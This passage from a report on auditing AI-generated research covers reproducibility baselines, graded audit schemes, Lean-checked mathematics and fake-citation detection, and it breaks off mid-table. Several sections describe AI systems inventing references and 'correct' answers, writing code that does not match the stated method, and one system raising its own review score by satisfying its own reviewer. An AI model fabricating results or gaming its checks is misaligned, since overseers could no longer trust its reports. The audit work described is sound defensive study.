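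It is less clear whether the checks make results more reproducible. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) compared journals with different policies as part of SCORE, a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, on the credibility of social science. Of the papers tested, 71.9 percent reproduced exactly in journals that required shared data and code, 65.0 percent in journals that also ran checks, and 40.3 percent in journals with none of these policies. The 65.0 percent comes from very few papers, because only 3.2 percent of the 62 journals ran checks in 2018, the last year of the sample. The sample also ends before the American Economic Association began its current checks. By mid-2025, 19.4 percent of the journals ran checks, so a newer sample could give a better answer.

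Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, propose automating the data editor's job. Separate AI agents would extract a paper's results, run its code, look for coding errors and try other reasonable analyses. Each part of the analysis would get a green, amber or red badge before publication. They ask for $10 million over three years, mostly from the US National Science Foundation, and aim to check 15,000 papers in that time, at about $670 per paper including the cost of building the system. Afterwards, publishers, universities and companies would share the cost. No pilot had tested these targets when the proposal appeared.

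### Registered reports

In a registered report, authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they have any results. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. Reviewers check this in a second review after the study is finished.

The format is meant to prevent after-the-fact selection and the habit of publishing only positive findings. There are signs of both problems in the literature. In another part of SCORE, Tyner and colleagues (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026) took every main claim from 200 papers and estimated that 89.6 percent of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant. Brodeur and colleagues found a large jump in the number of published results just past the usual significance threshold, but the jump disappeared when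 other researchers reanalysed the same data.

Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, expect that registering analysis plans in advance would remove much of the tendency for original authors to find stronger effects than reanalysts do. They doubt it would reduce disagreement among reanalysts, because a registered plan is still only one of several defensible ones. Their study did not test this hypothesis.

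Waiting weeks for people to review a plan would be awkward for an AI system that finishes a draft in twelve hours. The dated plan itself transfers easily to AI-generated research, and Fujimura's agent already commits one to the record before its experiments. But a system can run an experiment first and write the plan afterwards, and a record that the system keeps itself is weak evidence that it didn't. A copy lodged with someone else before the first run would be stronger evidence.

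Auditors can follow the same rule. In SCORE, the teams reproducing papers had to register what would count as success before they started, which made it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the output.

### How often does human-written research pass?

SCORE and the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who reanalyse published studies, provide the best recent baselines. SCORE involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). SCORE's three main papers, one each on reproducibility, robustness and replicability, draw on studies published between 2009 and 2018 in well-regarded social and behavioural science journals. The Institute's project, led by Brodeur, covers economics and political science articles from 2022 and 2023.

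| Project | Sample | What counted as a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE, reproducibility (Miske and colleagues) | 145 papers, 553 claims | Precise: every statistic identical. Approximate: all within 15 percent, and p-values within 0.05 | 52.6% of papers precise, 72.1% at least approximate |
| SCORE, robustness (Aczel and colleagues) | 100 studies, one claim each, 504 reanalyses | The reanalyst reached the original conclusion | 74% of reanalyses |
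| SCORE, replicability (Tyner and colleagues) | 164 papers, 274 claims | A statistically significant result in the original pattern, on data that the original study had not used | 49.3% of papers, 55.1% of claims |
| Institute for Replication, reproducibility (Brodeur and colleagues) | 110 articles | The original data and code gave the published results | 85% |
| Institute for Replication, robustness (Brodeur and colleagues) | 2,695 reanalyses of significant estimates from those articles | Still significant, in the same direction | 72% |

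(A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect.)

**Reproducibility.** The SCORE team began with 600 papers and could get the authors' data for only 146 of them. For some of the others they rebuilt the dataset from its original source. Success depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with. The counts in this table aren't whole numbers because a paper with several claims can pass in part:

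| What the analysts had | Papers | Precise | At least approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| The authors' data, with new code written from the paper | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Source data only, with the dataset and code both rebuilt | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

The top row is re-execution, and even there only 62.6 percent of the papers reproduced with little more effort than pressing "run". The middle row is close to an independent rebuild. Its lower pass rate doesn't show that those papers were worse, because gaps in the written method or the analysts' own mistakes can also cause a mismatch.

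The share of papers that reproduced at least approximately falls from 72 percent to 17.5 percent if papers without available data count as failures. Miske and colleagues treat the lower figure as the share of papers an outsider can verify, and think the higher one is probably closer to the share that report their results accurately. Audits of AI-generated work also have to decide whether incomplete bundles count as failures, so they should report the rate both ways.

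**Robustness.** Aczel and colleagues gave the data and original paper for each of their 100 studies to at least five analysts, who each chose how to test the same claim. Although 74 percent of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion, all the analysts agreed with it in only 34 percent of the studies. Effect sizes varied more. Only about a third of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's d, which measures effects in standard deviations, and 57 percent fell within 0.20. Conclusions from experiments held up better than those from observational data. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly did not agree with the original more often, though most rated themselves highly.

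**Replicability.** Tyner and colleagues repeated studies, most with samples large enough to have a very good chance of detecting an effect of the original size. About half of the repeats succeeded, and the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to one of 0.10. Some of the repeats were new analyses of existing data, which the original authors had not used, rather than new experiments. The success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent across thirteen measures of successful replication.

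Multiplying the SCORE rates would not give a valid estimate of how many papers would pass all three tests, because the three teams drew different samples from overlapping pools of papers. Aczel and colleagues dropped any paper that had already failed a reproduction attempt, so their robustness figure describes a group that had mostly passed an earlier check. Data availability limited which papers Miske's team could test, which favoured economics and political science. Tyner's team could repeat only the studies it had the people and money for, and psychology rose from 25 percent of the eligible papers to 35 percent of the completed ones.

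The Institute for Replication's 85 percent comes from a favourable sample. All the journals required authors to share data and code, most had a data editor, and the replication teams mostly chose their own papers from a shortlist. The teams also fixed small problems, such as missing software packages, without counting them as failures. Brodeur and colleagues say the result may be an upper bound.

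The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Rerunning the code alone would not reveal some of these errors, such as large-scale duplication of observations or mislabelling of who received the treatment. Some teams also rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. Of 23 such attempts, three produced major differences from the original results and ten produced minor ones.

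This kind of checking takes far longer than a peer review. Teams spent 13 active days on average, with wide variation, and many took part in one-day events that the Institute calls replication games. Researchers who wanted to improve their skills and support open science did most of the work. More experienced teams found lower rates of robustness, so a pass from a novice is weaker evidence. The Institute sends each report to the original authors before release. About two-thirds of the teams said this contact improved their report, often because the authors could explain a variable or supply missing data. Auditors of AI-generated work could likewise let whoever ran the system respond before release, although that person may know less about the code than a human author would.

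Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to using robustness and replication results as general grades of scientific quality. She accepts automated checks for invented citations or results that don't reproduce, because a paper that fails them may not be what it claims to be. Agreement between analyses is harder to interpret. The analyses people try are not a random sample of all reasonable ones, so 74 percent agreement does not mean a 74 percent chance that the claim is true. Several analyses can also agree because they share a flaw. And once a check determines which papers get attention, authors will put their effort into passing it. These checks can still be useful, but her argument is a good reason to report each check's result separately instead of combining them into a score.

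In Google's audit, 42 of the 60 re-run scores, or 70 percent, matched the paper. The fairest human comparison is with papers that came with data and code. For those, SCORE found reproduction rates of 75 percent for precise matches and 88 percent for at least approximate ones, and the Institute found a rate of 85 percent. On this evidence, AI-generated papers do somewhat but not dramatically worse, and the best system in the audit had no failures. The fields and tolerances differ, so small gaps between these rates are not meaningful.

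The gap looks wider when someone reads the code. Google's judges found serious mismatches between method and code in 26 of 60 papers (43 percent). The Institute's 25 percent covers many kinds of coding error, including minor ones, though its teams probably missed some. An auditor who only re-ran the code of AI-generated papers, as a data editor does, would therefore be using a check designed for authors who usually describe the method they coded.

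## Which graded schemes have been proposed, and how do their levels relate?

Several groups have designed audit schemes specifically for AI-generated research, and four from 2026 differ considerably. The PROOF Ladder mostly grades how well a project keeps its records and whether others can regenerate its output. ARIS checks whether experiments support the claims based on them, while Clarus adjusts the depth of checking to the risk. The fourth, a proposal for academic publishing, grades the human contribution separately from the quality of the work. A study could therefore correctly get a high grade from one scheme and a low grade from another.

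### The PROOF Ladder

Barnes named his six-step scale after provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. He published it in November 2026 for numerical research in which AI agents write the code. Each step adds requirements to the ones before it:

- Self-consistent: the code and data agree with each other, a version-control system stores their past states, and automated tests cover most of the code, ideally at least 95 percent. The project may still exist only on the researchers' own computers.
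- Published: the researchers release the data and declare how they used and controlled AI.
- Reproducible: they add instructions for regenerating the results in a clean computing environment and confirm that they have done so themselves. File hashes let others compare their output with the original byte by byte.
- Traceable: they publish the full history from raw observations to finished figures, including every prompt to an agent and a "supervision log" of what people did without one.
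- Regenerated: a researcher uses the paper as a plan and builds a new analysis with at least one different AI agent. The new analysis must also be traceable, and its results must be acceptably close to the originals.
- Attested: independent, trusted parties confirm in public that they have regenerated the results with several agents.

Some of these requirements depend on decisions made long before the audit. The original paper has to state how close a regenerated result must be to the original, so nobody can widen the range after seeing the new numbers. The prompts are hard to recover if nobody saved them. Barnes sees no obvious way to handle older software whose developers started using AI agents partway through and kept no record of it.

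Even the first step can give false confidence. A passing test doesn't show that it would have caught an error, especially if the same agent wrote both the code and the test. Barnes suggests deliberately breaking the code, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and checking that a test then fails. He also warns that if an agent edits the script for step two of an analysis after step eight has used its output, the step-eight result is out of date, and the researcher may not notice. A program that compares file modification times can catch this.

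The ladder is based mainly on SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a community standard that helps companies check that nobody has maliciously altered the software they use. Barnes describes four SLSA levels for source code. The first requires version control, and the others add a record of where each change came from, continuous enforcement of the project's rules, and independent review by several trusted people. Barnes applies this approach to a different threat, an AI agent that changes files without the researcher noticing.

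This explains why the ladder relies so heavily on histories, hashes and attestations. It also explains the ladder's main limit, because a record that nobody altered a program doesn't show that the program was correct. Barnes says that even an attested result may be wrong about the world.

Barnes's ladder is also untested. He calls its levels "somewhat arbitrary", and vaibify, the software he built to support them, only takes projects as far as Reproducible. He leaves open whether reaching the top level with agents would take people less effort than reaching Reproducible without agents.

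### ARIS, Clarus and two-layer certification

Yang, Li and Li (2026), in *ARIS*, describe an AI research system with a built-in audit. One model does the research, and by default a model from a different family reviews it, for example a GPT model reviewing Claude's work. The reviewer opens the files itself instead of relying on the first model's summary. The audit has three stages, which follow the production of the paper:

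- Experiment integrity: the reviewer reads the evaluation code and output, looking for five problems. These are "correct" answers that a model made up, scores divided by a quantity taken from the model's own predictions, numbers missing from the result files, measures that the code defines but never runs, and claims that go beyond what the experiments tested.
- Claim records: the reviewer marks each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated, and links it to its evidence. A claim from an experiment that failed the first stage can't count as fully supported until someone fixes the problem.
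- Paper claims: a new reviewer with no memory of the project compares the paper's numbers with the claim records and the raw results. It also looks for cherry-picked seeds and for settings that differ from the ones the code used.

Re-running the code would not expose the first two problems in the integrity stage. Suppose a program has to find 100 faulty parts, and it flags 50 parts, 40 of them faulty. It has found 40 percent of the faulty parts. If the code divides by the 50 flagged parts instead of the 100 faulty ones, it will report 80 percent every time it runs.

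The ARIS audit is advisory, so a failure lowers the verdict on later claims but doesn't stop the project. There is little evidence that it works. In one documented overnight run, the system launched more than 20 experiments, removed unsupported claims and raised its internal review score from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. Yang and colleagues don't generalise from this run. The higher score is weak evidence of correctness because the system was trying to satisfy the objections of the same reviewer that assigned it. The run also doesn't provide a recall or false-flag rate.

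*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where AI agents, people and laboratories can share research projects. The paper argues that scrutiny should rise with risk, because audits cost money, cause delays and can reach wrong verdicts. A minor intermediate result may need only a check that the task finished and that its evidence can be traced. Results that affect later experiments, the division of credit or the use of physical equipment may need independent review or a human decision.

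Clarus offers three kinds of audit. The first uses simple rules to check that a task ran, produced output and has complete references to its evidence. The second uses a language model to judge whether the output meets the task's goal, and the third compares several independent attempts at the same task. The rule for choosing checks by risk is sensible, but Guo and colleagues illustrate it with examples and give no way to measure risk, so two auditors could follow it and choose different checks.

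*Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that journals and conferences certify knowledge and human contribution separately. The first layer covers methods, evidence and statistics, as peer review already does. The second grades a paper by whether the best AI system available at the time of submission could have made the same contribution. If it could, the work is Category A. Category B work needed human judgement at identifiable stages, and Category C work began with an idea that AI systems at the time could not have produced. The grade doesn't change as AI improves. It also doesn't measure value, since a large replication study can be Category A and very useful, and a Category C idea can be wrong.

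Lu and colleagues argue that mistakenly grading an AI-generated paper Category C does no harm to knowledge, because the first layer has already established that the work is valid. This argument relies heavily on ordinary peer review, which missed about two-thirds of the major errors planted in medical manuscripts.

One of Lu and colleagues' hypothetical examples also shows how hard it is to keep the layers apart, because the same judgement earns credit for the human contribution and decides whether the claim is sound. A program searches for the best sizes for a circuit's components, and a language model suggests which groups of designs it can skip. The search gets faster, but partly because the model sometimes fails to apply a constraint and rules out valid designs. Lu and colleagues would give Category B to a paper in which a person spots this. If nobody spotted it, the paper would claim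 a speed-up that is partly false, and it ought to fail the first layer.

Lu and colleagues tried the framework on two submissions they constructed themselves. This shows that the rules can produce a verdict, but not that real reviewers would agree on it.

### Comparing the schemes

| Audit level | PROOF Ladder | ARIS | Clarus | Two-layer certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Self-consistent | None, because a model makes the comparisons | Rule-based audit | None |
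| Reading | Self-consistent, in part: researchers verify their own results | All three stages | Language-model audit | First layer |
| Re-execution | Reproducible | None | None | None |
| Robustness check | None | None | None | None |
| Independent rebuild | Regenerated and Attested | None | Comparison of independent attempts, for single tasks | None |
| New-data replication | None | None | None | None |
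| Outside the six levels | Published and Traceable | None | Credit and reputation | Second layer |

The matches are approximate. None of the four schemes requires a robustness check or new data, the two levels that test whether a finding depends on one set of choices or one dataset. Barnes deliberately excludes new experiments, leaving them to the scientific work that comes after the ladder. ARIS can run further experiments when its reviewer asks for them, but they aren't a stage of its audit.

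The two-layer proposal has one procedure that resembles an independent rebuild. To dispute a Category C grade, a challenger gives an AI system the evidence available at the time of submission and checks whether it can produce the same work. If it can, that counts against the grade for human contribution, whereas success in an ordinary rebuild would support the result.

### Good records and good evidence

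Published and Traceable grade a project's records, while the first two stages of ARIS grade the evidence for the project's claims. Auditors need both, since a reviewer can't find made-up answers in an evaluation script that nobody kept. But a project can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by keeping complete records of a bad experiment.

The audit in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* measured both. It covered a research system called XCIENTIST and three competing systems on three tasks. For each claim, the auditors asked whether the records supported it, contradicted it or left the matter undecided. They made separate checks against the cited sources, the code and the experimental results, so one claim could count more than once. These are the totals of the published counts:

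| System | Checks | Contradicted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7%) |
| Three competing systems | 344 | 14 (4%) | 172 (50%) |

XCIENTIST's builders ran the audit, so the comparison isn't independent. Even if the results are accurate, most of XCIENTIST's advantage is in record-keeping. The audit's headline measure adds contradicted and undecided claims together, so a poorly documented system can score as badly as one that makes false claims. The paper says readers need the separate counts to interpret that measure. Half of the competitors' checks were undecided, and these figures don't show how many of those claims were false.

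### Do the levels form an order?

A study can pass one of the six audit levels without passing every level below it, as two versions of the invented document-sorting study show.

In the first version, the code refers to a folder that exists only on the original computer, so it crashes everywhere else and the study fails re-execution. Another team writes its own program from the paper, collects new documents and finds the same three-point lead. The finding is true, and the study passes new-data replication even though its original code is broken.

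In the second version, the code runs without errors, but some test documents are also in the training set. The study passes re-execution, a robustness check with new seeds, and a rebuild on the same documents, but it fails a reading, which might have taken an hour.

A much easier check, a literature search, would have caught a false claim made in October 2025. OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions that other people had already published. The website that listed the problems used "open" to mean only that its owner, Thomas Bloom, did not know of a solution. The announcement was therefore wrong even if all the proofs were correct.

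Some levels depend on others. An auditor has to get the original program running before varying its settings, so re-execution usually comes before a robustness check. An independent rebuild starts from the paper, so it can go ahead when the code is missing or broken. New-data replication can use either the original program or a rebuilt one. Reading doesn't require a working program.

Barnes's steps are strictly ordered by definition, because a project can't reach one without meeting all the earlier requirements. If the original researchers have lost their prompts, a finding can't get past Reproducible even if five independent groups regenerate it, so it gets the same grade as one that nobody else has tested. An audit of the six levels has the opposite problem if it reports only the highest one passed. The leaking study would get credit for a successful rebuild, and the report would omit its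 failed reading.

### How the series changes by field

In machine learning, much of the variation between runs can come from random seeds, so a robustness check often means retraining with different seeds. Training can also take more compute than any other part of the study, so an auditor may re-run only the evaluation on a saved model. This tests the score but not whether the described training method produced that model. If new test cases are easy to collect, trying the saved model on them can take less compute than retraining, even though new data normally comes last in the series.

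Rerunning a simulation study's code regenerates the whole dataset, but the output may not be identical even when nothing is wrong. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first, then 0.3, gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first, then 0.1, gives 0.6. Barnes notes that multithreading and processor settings can prevent an exact match. Auditors should therefore agree on a tolerance before they compare results.

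A robustness check on a simulation might use a finer grid or shorter time steps, and a rebuild would use a separately written program. Two programs can still agree because both leave out the same physical process. Testing for that requires comparing the simulation with real observations, which is the closest equivalent to new-data replication.

Laboratory work lacks a middle level. An auditor can re-run the analysis of a chemistry experiment on the original measurements, but repeating the experiment generates new data, so the audit jumps from a simple calculation to the level that takes the most effort. Guo and colleagues list the practical obstacles to repeating experiments: equipment may be available only at certain times, its calibration can drift, experiments use up samples, and some failures can't be retried.

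For these reasons, much of the evidence for a laboratory audit has to be recorded during the experiment. Guo and colleagues propose a package containing the commands sent to the equipment, the instrument readings, file hashes, safety reports and the reasons for any failures. This would help an auditor check that an experiment took place and followed its protocol, but an accurate log does not prevent a wrong result if the sample was contaminated. The proposal is untested on real laboratory hardware, which Clarus does not yet control.

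### Mathematics and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has a check that the other fields lack. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm that every step follows from the previous ones. Anyone can run the check again, and a successful check establishes that the proof is correct. Mathematics has no real equivalent of the random seeds and new measurements that matter in other fields, though a second proof by a different route would be a kind of independent rebuild.

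Lean can't establish whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone can therefore prove in Lean that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, although in ordinary arithmetic 3 − 5 is −2. The proof is correct, but it proves a different statement from the one a reader might expect. An author can also add an assumption as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

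On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. People still have to check the others by reading them, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may contain errors.

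Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because one contained a sign error that affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release, but that figure isn't an estimate of the error rate, because experts had barely started reading and some of the corrections may have been minor.

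Infobae says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the issues.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, Infobae reports. He is most concerned about those without a Lean proof, and he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those failures matter little for the Lean-checked results, because a valid proof is no weaker when the model fails on other problems. In machine learning, by contrast, picking the best of 4,000 attempts could make a useless method look good. The failures matter more for the results without a Lean proof. If OpenAI chose manuscripts that looked convincing, some could still be wrong, and the number of failures would help readers judge how far to trust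 the model's unchecked work.

Formal checking can take less time than the research. OpenAI says its model spent about 88 hours on its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours formalising and verifying it. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

An earlier OpenAI release, of ten results in August 2026, made that comparison easier. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an index that gives the name, file and axioms for each of twelve formal statements, so a reader checking the translation can examine twelve statements instead of 249 pages. However, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the same model solved the problems and then wrote the formal versions. If the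 model misunderstood a problem, the paper and the Lean file could contain the same misunderstanding, so it is safer to compare the formal statement with an independent description of the problem than with the model's paper.

A correct result may also be of little use if nobody can understand it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one of the October papers, on one of his favourite problems, so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out as a journal editor. A Lean check could confirm such a proof without helping anyone learn from it or judge its importance.

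The October release would also get a low grade on the PROOF Ladder. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI keeps earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public. But OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. It did not publish the prompts, so the collection can't count as Traceable. These gaps don't weaken a Lean-checked proof whose formal statement is right, because its correctness doesn't depend on how the model found it.

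## What can be checked without running the study?

Consistency checks and reading can both reveal a lot about a study without anyone running it, but they fail in different ways. A consistency check cannot detect a wrong result that is the same in every file. A reader can sometimes work out that such a result is wrong, but will also object to results that are right.

Dong (2026) made the most direct comparison in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, trying both methods on the same reported results and datasets. References are simpler to check, and researchers have already checked millions of them.

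### Resolving a reference

To check a reference, a program has to find the work it points to. This is easiest when the reference has a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for most journal articles. The program looks up the DOI in a database and compares the record's title, authors, journal and year with those in the reference. Confirming that the DOI exists isn't enough, because a language model can attach a real DOI to an invented title.

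If a reference has no DOI, the program searches by title and picks the closest result. The pipeline in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) retrieves ten candidates from OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, and chooses among them by title, first author and year.

Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives the scoring rules for a free tool of this kind. It first asks Crossref, a large database of works with DOIs, for three candidates. If the best one scores below 70 out of 100, or any details conflict, it also searches OpenAlex and another index, Semantic Scholar, and compares the author lists. It measures how alike two titles are with this formula, in which an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character:

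similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer title)

Suppose a paper cites "Sorting documents with large networks", and the closest real title is "Sorting documents with small networks". The tool ignores spaces and capitals, which leaves 33 characters in each title. Turning "small" into "large" takes five edits, so the similarity is 1 − 5/33, or about 85 percent. If only half the authors match, the score drops to 85 − 0.5 × (100 − 50) = 60, and a 20-point penalty for the wrong authors lowers it to 40. The tool treats a work as real only if the score is above 50, so it would reject this reference. If all the authors had matched, the tool would have accepted it, which is probably right, since the citing author may have misremembered one word.

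A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fake. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a search of a local index matched 95.1 percent of references. Manual checks showed that the rest were mostly non-academic sources or titles that the software had extracted badly. The study therefore estimates how far the unmatched share has risen above its level before language models, without labelling individual references as fake. This is useful for following a trend, but someone auditing one paper needs to recheck each unmatched entry. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, a model with web access does this second check, and human judgements agreed with the final verdicts in 93 percent of cases.

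*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured the errors of such checkers on a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries. Of these, 1,036 are valid, and each of the others has one of 14 kinds of fault, from a DOI that leads nowhere to an entirely invented paper. The results below come from a public subset of 1,119 entries. The models that could not look anything up had to judge each entry from memory.

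| Checker | Recall | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no lookups | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookups | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, no lookups | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no lookups | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Database access helped GPT-5.1 catch more fakes, but the model also flagged more valid entries, because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing. The checker in the last row avoids this by sending an entry to the model only when a rule-based program can't settle it. Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit. They also found that most models flag too many papers published after their training data ends, which makes them less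 reliable for auditing new research that cites recent work.

Kim and colleagues show that which reference checker comes first depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference. If a real paper is listed under the wrong conference, some people would call the reference hallucinated and others would call it careless. An audit report should therefore count works that don't exist separately from real works with wrong details.

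False flags matter more when fake references are rarer. In Google's 75-paper audit, 42 of DeepScientist's 201 references did not exist. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed as it did on the benchmark, it would flag about 38 of those and 26 of the 159 real ones, so about 60 percent of its flags would be correct. In a literature with one fake per 24,000 references, even the checker in the last row would raise nearly 900 false flags for every correct one.

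### The Lancet audit of 2.47 million papers

The rate in published biomedical research is roughly one in 24,000, according to an audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. They examined 2,471,758 papers dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Of the about 125.6 million references in those papers, the team kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, which points to one record in the main biomedical index.

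CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team's software retrieved the record behind each reference's identifier and scored how closely the record's text matched the citation. A series of filters then removed false alarms from the mismatches. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that the team used AI to distinguish fabrications from differences in format, such as an abbreviated title. The software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining references. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work, and as a reference error if the work existed under a different identifier.

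An audit of peer-reviewed medical papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 among papers from the start of 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two, but in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

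The team estimated a precision of 91 percent, so around 360 of the 4,046 may be real works. That would be about one false flag per 270,000 references, far lower than any rate in Kim and colleagues' table. The filters and repeated searches make such a rate possible, but they may also discard an unknown number of fabricated references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the validation did not estimate recall and lists the missing 23 percent of references as a limitation. This gap probably matters a great deal, because a work that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own. An invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. The true rate is therefore likely to be higher than one in 277.

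The audit can't establish where the fake citations came from. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with language models would have started to appear, but the team also mentions paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in indexing as possible explanations. Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI tool he was using to polish a paper inserted a fake citation, which got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

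These lookups don't show whether a real reference supports the sentence citing it. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that AI research systems link each key claim to its specific evidence and record any conflicting evidence. An auditor could then read one passage instead of a whole paper. They suggest measuring how many claims have such links, how many links lead to evidence that supports the claim, and how much effort checking them takes. Code could count the links, but someone would still have to read the passages to check them.

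### Matching a number to its source

A program can check numbers more strictly because it can compare them exactly. Dong's experiments use CrossAudit, software that checks work written by a language model. Ordinary code examines the files first, and then an auditor model from a different vendor reads them. The model that wrote the work must name its evidence so that the code can verify it.

The invented document-sorting paper claims an accuracy of 84.2 percent. CrossAudit requires the report to attach a note to that number, naming a file and quoting the exact words the number came from. The checking program looks for those words in the file and, if it finds them, compares the number in them with the one in the report. The entry in the results file cites a line of the run log, so an auditor can trace the number to the point in the run where it was printed. A number with no note fails automatically,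 as does a result that depends on a missing input file.

This is safer than searching the logs for "84.2", which might appear in a different experiment. But the note can quote a line from the wrong run, and the numbers will still match. Most of the unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample were real numbers from the wrong place, so the note should identify the run, dataset and measure as well as the quoted words.

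To test the check, Dong built 74 small sets of results from SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems with tests written by scientists. Each set had a program, its inputs, a run log, a results file and a one-paragraph report. Dong then made a faulty copy of each set. In 49 of the copies, the records did not match, for example because the report had two digits swapped. The other 25 were consistent fabrications, in which the log, the results file and the report all gave the same wrong result, either 1,000 times too large or 5 percent off. The auditor model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each set four times, and Dong counted the set as flagged if the model found a fault serious enough to block the work in any of the four readings.

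| Type of set | Number | Flagged by number tracing | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records disagree | 49 | 49 | Not a separate test, because the model saw the tracing results |
| Consistent fabrication | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Clean | 74 | 0 | 12 |

Number tracing made no mistakes on the faults it was built for but could not detect the others. The model caught fabrications by working out from the code what the result should be. In one case, it calculated that two probability distributions differed by 1 on a standard measure, but the report gave 1,000. Its reasoning was sound for 21 of the 23 fabrications it flagged, and for the other two it reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation.

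Eight of the model's 12 flags on supposedly clean sets identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a report saying that the program read its inputs from a file when they were written into the code. Counting all 12 flags as false gives a false-flag rate of 16 percent, but without those eight sets the rate is 4 in 66, or 6 percent. Anyone measuring an auditor should read its flags on supposedly clean work before counting them as false.

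Re-running the programs also exposed 70 of the 74 faults. A model's hand calculation is therefore most useful when a program can't be re-run, but the calculation has to be short. The programs here produced at most ten numbers, and a model can't work out the result of a week of training by reading the code.

### Checking a dataset

Dong's data study compared a model with a program that checks a table against its documentation. The data came from four public datasets on concrete strength, aerofoil noise, power-plant output and superconductors. Each of the 280 test items had 120 rows and a card explaining the columns and units. Half were clean, and Dong planted one of seven faults in each of the others, with 20 items per fault. The program applied rules from the card, for instance that a column could not contain negative values.

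| Method | Faulty tables flagged (of 140) | Clean tables flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
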